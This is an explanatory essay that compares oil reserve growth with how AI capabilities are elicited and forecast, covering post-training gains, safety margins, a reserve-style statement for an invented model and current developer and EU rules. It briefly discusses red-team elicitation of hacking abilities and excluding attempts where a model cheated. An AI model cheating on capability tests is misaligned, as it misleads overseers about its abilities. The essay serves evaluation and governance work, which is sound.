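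Anyone using the model today benefits from gains like these, much as a new pipeline can make a remote oil field worth producing. But to find out how much elicitation adds, a forecaster would have to keep the software and instructions fixed along with the weights.

### Months, work or tokens

An oil field's age is a useful proxy for the effort put into it because operators usually keep working on a field for decades. Months since release, the easiest equivalent for a model, is less reliable because many people stop working on a model as soon as a better one appears. Two models of the same age may have received very different amounts of effort.

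Researcher time is closer to the real cause, but few testers record it. It is also hard to count, because a method that took one team a year to develop may take the next team an afternoon to copy. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* gives an example from a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condensed the history when it grew long. Another team that knows which two settings to change can do the same with very little work.

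The token budget is the easiest of the three to control, since a tester can set it exactly and repeat the run later. But it leaves out improvements in method. GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score while writing a sixth as many tokens, so a curve based on tokens alone would have predicted a fall. A workable growth function would probably need to include both the token budget and the date of the newest method used.

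### Old models tested with newer methods

Some published results come close to the repeated measurements that a growth function needs. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos collected scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The table shows their figures for GPT-3.5.

| Method | Method published | Score | Computing power per answer, compared with no added method |
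|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.1% | 1 |
| ReAct | October 2022 | 56.9% | unknown |
| Reflexion, in which the model reviews its failures and tries again | March 2023 | 68.1% | about 30 times |
| LATS, which searches through many attempts | October 2023 | 86.9% | 80 to 168 times |

With LATS, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 without any added method, which averaged 79 percent. But GPT-3.5's rise of nearly 39 points reflects far more computing power as well as better methods. OpenAI also updated GPT-3.5 during 2023, so the scores may not all come from the same weights. Four papers that tested GPT-4 without an added method reported 67, 80, 82 and 87 percent. Since the same model's score can vary by 20 points between papers, a forecaster cannot assume that a rise across results from different papers is growth.

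Gundlach and colleagues later reported that their leaderboard data included too few measurements over time to show how scaffolds had improved or how much more they could improve.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to a growth function by pooling thousands of post-trained models. For each amount of pre-training compute, it estimates a ceiling, the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. The ceiling rises with compute along an S-shaped curve and then levels off. For base models trained with 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling is 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on hard mathematics problems.

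Researchers tested whether the ceiling on scores at a given level of compute changes over time. They fitted a curve that about 98 percent of one period's models scored below, then compared it with the next period's models. If post-training had not improved, about 2 percent of the newer models should have scored above the old curve. On four of the six tests, the share was within 2 percentage points of that, so the ceiling hardly moved, but in mathematics it kept rising. A forecaster could therefore expect little growth on those four tests and more in mathematics. However, the comparisons end in March 2025, and none of the tests lets a model use tools. The curve also describes groups of models with similar compute and doesn't track any one model over time.

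### A forecast of tenfold a year

Lifland and colleagues made their forecast in 2024 for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. They wanted to know how dangerous a model might become after its developer published the weights or someone stole them. They started from compute-equivalent gains, the measure Davidson and colleagues had proposed, and adjusted each published figure to their guess for an average task.

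Enhancements overlap, so their gains cannot simply be multiplied. Lifland and colleagues shrank the smaller gain by raising it to a power between 0 and 1:

combined gain = larger gain × (smaller gain)ᶜ

For example, they put the gain from two earlier tools at 9 and the gain from Toolformer at 7. They judged that Toolformer overlapped heavily with the earlier tools and set the exponent *c* to 0.3, which gives a combined gain of 9 × 7⁰·³, or about 16. Without overlap, the combined gain would have been 63.

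They used a similar formula to combine five kinds of enhancement, with an exponent of 0.6 for the second-largest gain, 0.36 for the third, and so on. Their figures for October 2023 give a total of about 45,000. A line through the totals for different dates rises about tenfold a year.

The exponent of 0.6 was largely a matter of judgement, and the forecast is sensitive to it. An exponent of 0.3 gives growth of about fourfold a year, and 0.8 gives about fortyfold. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the figure of tenfold too seriously. The trend is also inflated because the newer methods tended to use more computing power and because researchers tend to publish results on tasks where their method works well. But the forecast left out many enhancements that nobody had measured in this way, and Lifland and colleagues expected these errors to roughly cancel out.

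A more basic problem is that the line combines results from many models. They expected returns on a single model to diminish and eventually stop. They doubted that any enhancement could make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so they concluded that GPT-2's gain on that task must be below 10,000. Their total of 45,000 exceeds that limit, although it is for a hypothetical average task.

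They recommended testing combinations of enhancements on fixed models and forecasting the scores directly. An Epoch AI newsletter on software progress still lists the speed of post-training progress as an open problem. It cites one other yearly figure, an informal estimate of threefold from Anthropic's safety policy, for which Anthropic gave no reasoning. Over two years, threefold yearly growth compounds to a factor of 9, and tenfold yearly growth to a factor of 100.

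### Forecasts for the start of 2026

Forecasts of new models are easier to check. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of the best agents in January 2026. They first used release dates to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a test score. The method's typical error on past data was about 9.5 percentage points, but some of the periods it predicted lasted only two months.

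They made a low forecast for agents in their own simple scaffold and a high one that also used the best published results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed a year earlier.

| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
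| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast was 6 points too high for software repair and 16 points too low for cybersecurity. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the test's seven tasks, but it is far above the forecast of 0.73.

Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 led an official run that used a simple scaffold, scoring 76.8 percent. That is 23 points above the low forecast, which was for simple setups. The same model had the best score in the table, 80.9 percent. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate setups, but the actual gap for the leading model was about 4.

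Their predicted dates show the same pattern. They expected the best agents to reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and an April leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9 percent. They expected agents in a simple scaffold to take until January 2028, but by September 2026, ten models on Vals AI's leaderboard had passed 90 percent with only a command line.

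Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because nearly all their data came from models that predate the shift to reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance, after which performance improved two to three times as fast as before. Training for reasoning probably gave the models some of the abilities that elaborate scaffolds had supplied.

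All these forecasts are about the best model available on a given date. They are more like forecasts of new oil discoveries than forecasts of growth in a known field. Even an accurate one would not show how much Claude Opus 4.5 will improve by 2028.

### Extending a curve from two measurements

For a single model, a forecaster could start from the token budget. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That 25-fold increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, and the success rate rose by 25 percentage points, so each doubling added about 5.4 points on average. At that rate, two more doublings, to 200 million tokens, would raise the success rate to 30 + 2 × 5.4, or about 41 percent.

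This straight line cannot continue forever in either direction. It would exceed 100 percent beyond 13 more doublings from 50 million tokens, and fall below zero at about 1 million tokens. The true curve must therefore bend at both ends, but the two measurements do not show where. The table compares four curves that pass through both points.

| Curve | Forecast at 200 million tokens | Forecast at 800 million tokens |
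|---|---|---|
| No further gains after 50 million | 30% | 30% |
| S-shaped, levelling off at 35% | 34% | 35% |
| Straight line | 41% | 52% |
| S-shaped, levelling off at 100% | 51% | 72% |

The straight-line forecast would be much too high if performance plateaued at a low level. That could happen if the model lacked a skill that most of the remaining tasks require, since more tokens would not supply it. But the forecast could also be too low, because an S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle and this model may only now be approaching that part.

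Another measurement between the two points may not help, because at 10 million tokens the straight line and the curve that levels off at 35 percent both give 17.5 percent. To tell them apart, the tester has to pay for runs with more than 50 million tokens. Even then, the result would apply only to today's methods, and a change like the one OpenAI made to its two settings could move the whole curve.

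### What oil forecasts suggest

Oil forecasters learned that a few unusual fields can supply much of the total growth. Progress in AI software looks similarly uneven. A study described in the Epoch AI newsletter found that training became more than 20,000 times as efficient at large scale in the change from an older kind of language model to a modern one. Two innovations accounted for most of that gain. The study concerns the training of new models, but the gains that Davidson and colleagues reported from enhancing existing models also vary widely. An average growth rate would be too high for most models and far too low for a few.

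Schmoker and Klett applied an American curve to the rest of the world, but published only a world total because they did not trust the curve for single countries or fields. A safety decision usually concerns one model, so it needs the kind of individual forecast they declined to make.

Applying a curve fitted on one task to another is also risky. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already score close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but well below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A curve fitted to mathematics scores would therefore predict too much growth on a test of knowledge. Gains also vary between models. A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another, and Lifland and colleagues mention that GPT-4 reportedly gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5.

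### From a forecast to a safety margin

Even a rough forecast can be useful if it tells a developer how early to act. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. If someone discovers a new technique after the release, the developer may learn too late that its safeguards were too weak. A safety margin allows for this by requiring the developer to act before the measured score reaches the level considered dangerous:

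score that triggers action = danger level − allowance for later gains − allowance for measurement error

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Forecasters think there is a 10 percent chance that its score will rise by more than 20 points within a year. The testers make 200 attempts, which at a score of around 35 percent leaves about a 5 percent chance that luck has made the result 6 or more points too low. The developer should then act once the measured score reaches 34 percent (60 − 20 − 6), for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or delaying the release.

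A developer that tests more often can use a smaller margin. If the gains come steadily and the developer retests every six months, it needs to allow for only 10 points of growth, and the trigger rises to 44 percent. The smaller margin is enough only if the developer can still restrict the model after the next test. Once it has published the weights, it cannot take them back, so the margin has to cover all later gains.

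If enhancements are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute each year, they are equivalent to about a 3.2-fold increase in six months, because 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10. The SaferAI forecast ranges from fourfold to fortyfold a year, so the six-month margin could be anywhere from 2 to 6.3 times.

A very wide margin can restrict models that are safe to release. Imagine 100 models that all score 45 percent on the hacking tasks, with the danger level still at 60. Over the next year, 90 of them gain 5 points and the other 10 gain 25, for an average gain of 7. If developers use the average as their margin, they will restrict only models that score at least 53 percent, so they will release all 100, and 10 of those will reach 70 percent. If they use a margin of 25 points, the threshold falls to 35 percent and they will restrict all 100, including 90 that would never have risen above 50.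 Restricting those 90 would not improve safety, and it would stop people from using them to find and repair flaws in their own software.

No single margin solves this problem, because all 100 models look the same on the first test. Developers would have to identify the models with the most room to improve, for example by fine-tuning each one on similar tasks or giving it a much larger budget. In the token example, testing with 200 million tokens instead of 50 million would cost up to four times as much per attempt. But it would show whether the model's success rate at that budget was closer to 30, 41 or 51 percent, so the margin would no longer have to allow for that difference.

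## Would reserve classes improve reports of what models can do?

Readers cannot tell from a single score how a model earned it. A score of 45 percent could come from a consistent model that solves the same 45 tasks out of 100 every time, or from an erratic one that solves each of the 100 tasks 45 percent of the time. With five tries at each task and a way to check the answers, the erratic model would solve about 95 tasks, while the consistent one would still solve 45. Petroleum engineers report separate figures for oil based on how certain they are of recovering it and whether recovery would be profitable. Similar classes might make reports on AI models clearer, but models differ from oil fields in several important ways.

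### Models have no in-place volume

Geologists can calculate how much oil a field holds before anyone decides how to extract it:

in-place volume = rock volume × share that can hold oil × porosity × oil saturation ÷ shrinkage factor

Porosity is the share of the rock that is pores, and oil saturation is the share of the pore space that contains oil. The shrinkage factor accounts for the volume oil loses as gas escapes from it on the way to the surface. Suppose a field has 2,000 million cubic metres of rock, of which 60 percent can hold oil, with a porosity of 20 percent and a saturation of 80 percent. It holds 192 million cubic metres of oil underground. Dividing by a shrinkage factor of 1.2 gives 160 million cubic metres at the surface, or about 1,000 million barrels.

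Nobody can calculate a recovery factor for a model. Engineers can count its weights and measure the computing power used to train it, but they cannot work out from either number how many software bugs it can fix. They therefore cannot say that testers have brought out, for example, 40 percent of what it can do.

Reserve classes can work without a figure for the total oil in the ground, however, because evaluators classify projects and the oil each would yield. Testers could similarly report how many tasks on a fixed list a model solves with each method. But the testers choose the list, so solving 40 of its 100 tasks is weak evidence of how the model would do on other tasks.

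Test scores also have no common unit like the barrel, so nobody can add a model's score in chemistry to its score in bookkeeping. A report could leave out the total. Someone worried about hacking and biological weapons needs a separate answer for each, and a low score in one does not make up for a high score in the other.

### Using a model does not use it up

A company's reserves shrink as it sells oil, but a model can correct the same set of accounts repeatedly without losing the ability to do so. Reports on models therefore need to give success rates and costs instead of remaining quantities. This difference weakens the comparison only slightly, because studies of reserve growth already add past production back to reserves.

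Test questions stop being useful as their answers leak and models become able to solve nearly all of them. Testers would have to keep writing new questions to keep reserve classes for AI capabilities up to date.

Models are also used for much less time than oil fields. Kern River was still producing more than a century after its discovery, while developers often replace a model within months. A reserve class might be out of date before anyone had used it, and there would be little time to learn whether the first estimates were too low. But a model still exists after its developer stops selling it, and if the weights are public, people can keep running it and applying new methods to it for years.

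### What tools and training add

Steam helps oil flow but does not create any, whereas a tool may do the work that testers credit to the model. The program that found duplicate expense claims did this for the choir treasurer. Petroleum evaluators classify a whole project, including its wells and pumps, and testers could likewise classify a model together with its tools. They could also give the same tools to a much weaker model. If the weaker model finds 90 percent of the duplicates with the program and the stronger one finds 95 percent, most of the credit belongs to the program.

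Further training is a bigger problem for the comparison because it may create abilities, and petroleum rules have no class for a method that might put new oil into the rock. Nobody can say for certain how much of DeepSeek's improvement in mathematics came from abilities its base model already had. Testers can partly avoid this problem by treating each saved set of weights as a separate model and stating how much training each result took. Readers could then distinguish an ability that appeared after 100 examples from one that took 5 million graded answers, even without knowing whether training elicited the ability or taught it.

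### Outsiders can extract too

An oil company can book reserves only if it firmly intends to develop them and has the necessary permits. An AI developer's intentions matter much less than what a particular group of outsiders could achieve, because anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can work on the model further.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how testers might find out whether attackers could get dangerous help from a model. The testers hire a "red team" to play the attackers, with at least as much skill and labour as the real attackers would have. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably be larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it stands in for. If the team fails to get dangerous help, those terrorists will probably fail too.

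No developer could hire a team that matches the whole community of AI researchers, whose methods will keep improving after the model is released. Repeating the test helps only while the developer can still restrict the model. A developer assigning a class to a dangerous ability would therefore have to state which attackers it assumes and what period the class covers.

### Caution points the other way

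A bank that lends against an oil field wants a low estimate because it loses money if the field produces less than expected. If engineers' low, middle and high estimates are 220, 300 and 390 million barrels, the bank will rely on the 220 million of proved reserves. Until 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission did not let companies report probable or possible reserves. A safety assessor has the opposite worry, that a model will turn out to be more capable than the tests showed, and so should plan around the high estimate.

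AI developers have written this reversed caution into their policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, the company would act as though a model had passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

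OpenAI faced this situation before releasing Astra. The company's highest cybersecurity level, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", but said Astra's preliminary results were too strong to rule out Critical. An oil company equally unsure about some barrels would have to leave them out of its proved reserves.

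The petroleum system can accommodate both kinds of caution because it reports a range. People who buy AI models for ordinary work need the low end, because they want to know what the model will do reliably. Safety assessors most need the high end, but that is the least certain figure for a model and much harder to estimate than it is for an oil field. A field can't yield more oil than it holds, so the volume in place limits even the most optimistic estimate, whereas testers have no such limit for a model.

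### Do the three causes of reserve growth fit?

Oil estimates grow because geologists find more oil in the field (geological growth), because operators recover a larger share of it (technological growth), or because the rules or prices behind the figures change (definitional growth). The table applies these categories to some of the gains already described.

| Gain | Closest cause | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
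| GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games roughly triples after OpenAI changes two settings | Technological | None; the weights stay the same |
| Scores rise when testers count the best of many answers instead of the last one | Definitional | None, unless users can also pick out the best answer |
| Models solve another 8 percent of AISI's tasks with 50 million tokens instead of 10 million | Technological or definitional | The cause depends on why the testers spent more |
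| Toolformer beats a much larger model at arithmetic | Technological | The calculator does the arithmetic |
| DeepSeek's success rate with a mapping program rises from 41 to 69 percent | None | Programmers improved the mapping program |
| Reinforcement learning raises a base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent | Technological, at least in part | Training may have added some of the ability |

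An increase in the token budget can fall under either of two causes, because Thompson and colleagues count price effects as definitional. If tokens become cheaper and testers keep the same dollar budget, the increase is definitional. If prices stay the same and testers pay for longer attempts, the increase is closer to drilling more wells.

Geological growth has almost no clear equivalent in AI models. At Wilmington, a seismic survey showed that the oil-bearing structure continued under the sea years before anyone developed that part. Testers have no dependable survey of this kind for models. They usually learn that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability, so discovery and extraction happen together. After GPT-3's release, people found many unexpected uses for it by trying new prompts, but this could equally count as technological growth.

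AI gains are easier to sort by what the testers changed, whether that was the weights, tools, budget or scoring rule. Anyone can check the change from a good description of the test without determining what the model could already do.

### A statement for an invented model

No developer, regulator or testing institute seems to have published a reserve-style statement for an AI model. The following example shows what one might contain, using an invented model, Larch, and invented figures.

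- **Model and date:** weights saved on 3 November 2026; testing finished on 1 December 2026.
- **Tasks:** 100 unpublished cybersecurity tasks, each with a program that checks the result.
- **Setup:** a simple scaffold with a command line and Python but no web access, and a version of Larch without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.
- **Standard attempt:** 10 million tokens, costing $2.
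- **Long attempt:** 50 million tokens, costing $10.
- **Checks:** staff read the record of every successful attempt and excluded any that involved cheating.

The testers gave Larch ten standard attempts at every task. They gave it ten long attempts at each task it had never solved, then fine-tuned it on 500 worked solutions to other tasks and gave it ten more long attempts at each task it still hadn't solved.

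| Class | Requirement | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shown reliably | At least 8 of 10 attempts succeed at $2 each | 40 |
| Shown rarely | 1 to 7 of 10 attempts succeed at $2 each | 15 |
| Shown at high cost | Larch succeeds only in $10 attempts | 8 |
| Shown after fine-tuning | Larch succeeds only after training on the 500 solutions | 7 |
| Inferred but untested | The testers expect success with 200 million tokens | 5 to 15 |
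| Neither shown nor inferred | No known method seems likely to work | 15 to 25 |

An ordinary report might give only the average success rate of the standard attempts. If Larch succeeded in 95 percent of its attempts at the 40 reliable tasks and 40 percent of its attempts at the 15 rare ones, that average would be 44 percent.

A company that wanted Larch to check its software every night would plan on the 40 reliable tasks. A safety assessor would count all 70 tasks that Larch solved at least once, because a patient attacker can keep trying, and would include as many as 15 inferred ones. Both would use the same tests, but the assessor's total could reach 85, nearly twice the average score.

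The statement also shows which results depend on the price of tokens. Suppose Larch solved five of the eight high-cost tasks in at least eight of its ten long attempts. If token prices fell by 80 percent, a long attempt would cost $2 and those five tasks would count as reliable, bringing the total of reliable tasks to 45.

The standard attempts cost $2,000, and the first long attempts, at 45 tasks, cost $4,500. If the fine-tuning cost $3,000, the final attempts at 37 tasks would bring the total to $13,200. Ten attempts with 200 million tokens at each of the 30 unsolved tasks would have cost another $12,000, so the testers inferred their result from how quickly success had risen with smaller budgets. The range of 5 to 15 is a judgement, and another team might reasonably choose a different one.

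### What the current rules require

The most detailed rules on elicitation are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can follow the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can also show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026.

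Companies that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. They must match the effort that likely misusers could make and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have. Their testers need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs that lower the scores. The Code gives 20 business days as an adequate testing period for most risks.

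The Code also requires a safety margin but does not set its size. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, improvements after the test and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Oil forecasters can measure that accuracy by comparing old estimates with later ones. AI developers have hardly any such record, so they can meet this part of the requirement only roughly.

Before releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report on how it elicited the model's abilities, the results of all relevant tests and the margin it used. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must update the report if further training, new tools or more computing power materially changes what the model can do. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

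The public is entitled to much less. Companies only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office should therefore receive most of the information in Larch's statement, but outside readers might not.

Developers' own policies once contained more exact rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for using 1 percent of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and a danger threshold. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

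Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. Some of its other tests left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but it extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

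The 2025 version of the policy required researchers to test models without their safety training and to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. It also allowed for improvements in the months after testing. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar months because it had no better unit. Calendar time is a poor measure of improvement, which is also why a model's age is a poor basis for a growth function. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

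Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) used similar units. The company aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's framework, which is also its public summary under the EU Code, refers to "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't state how large they are.

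System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often assign a model to a danger level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, rates all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in the ability to improve AI itself. Danger levels describe how much harm an ability could do, while reserve classes would describe how well testers had demonstrated it. A report could combine the two, as the McKelvey box combines certainty with feasibility. It might state that a model had reliably shown High abilities in cybersecurity and that its developer inferred Critical ones but had not demonstrated them, which would be more informative than "cannot rule out".

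Developers publish some details of their tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the EU Code's standard. One entry mentions flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five tries at each question in weapons tests. AISI wants testers to disclose their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a restrictive test. In March 2026 it found that only some organisations did so.

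### Who checks the figures?

Oil companies listed in the United States must report their proved reserves under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, and many hire independent consultants to review their estimates. But many national oil companies don't publish the data needed to verify their reserves, so the steep rises that OPEC members declared in the 1980s remain in dispute.

The EU Code requires companies to have qualified outsiders test their models as well, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the company searched early and could not find a suitable tester. A company that could not find a tester must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

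Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's board-level trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their comments. Anthropic calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for this work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google DeepMind's April 2026 update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

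Even a good auditor of AI capabilities would have less evidence than an auditor of oil reserves. Production eventually shows how much oil a field could yield, and a company that has overstated its reserves may have to publicly lower its estimate, as Shell did in 2004. A developer whose test missed an ability may never find out. If someone else later discovers the ability, it may be hard to tell whether the original testers were careless or the method that revealed it was new.

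### Clarity and false precision

A statement like Larch's would help readers avoid several common mistakes. They could see which tasks the model failed after expensive attempts and which the testers had not fully explored. They could also tell an occasional success from a dependable skill, and they would know from the date that newer methods might give different results.

But the table also looks more exact than it is. A task Larch solves 60 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of passing the test for reliability by luck, and one it solves 20 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of failing all ten standard attempts. If the testers repeated the exercise, some tasks would change class even with the same weights, scaffold and prices. More attempts would reduce this problem but raise the cost.

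The limits of $2 and eight successes out of ten are arbitrary too. A developer that wanted to impress customers could lower the required success rate, and one that wanted to avoid restrictions could leave out the fine-tuning. A regulator could prevent some of this by fixing the limits and the minimum effort before testing begins. Publishing the number of successes for every task would also let readers apply their own limits.

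Petroleum's percentages would be a poor addition to reports of what models can do. When engineers give a field a 90 percent chance of producing at least its proved reserves, others can later check whether about nine in ten such fields did. AI testers have no comparable record, so a 90 percent chance that Larch could solve 70 tasks would be a guess. Anthropic's sixfold buffer had the same fault, since the company's methods could not show whether a model met it. But a word like "appropriate" gives outsiders nothing to check. The counts in Larch's statement are more useful than unsupported figures or vague words, as long as readers treat them as results on 100 chosen tasks.

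Publishing every detail could also help attackers. They would learn from Larch's statement that 500 worked solutions are enough to unlock seven more hacking tasks. A developer could give the full version to regulators and outside testers and publish only the number of tasks in each class.

Even that short version would be useful. AI developers may be tempted to stress a model's abilities to customers and its limits to regulators, like the oil companies that kept separate figures for shareholders and banks. If everyone saw the same table, Larch's developer could not easily tell customers that the model solves 85 tasks and regulators that it solves 40.
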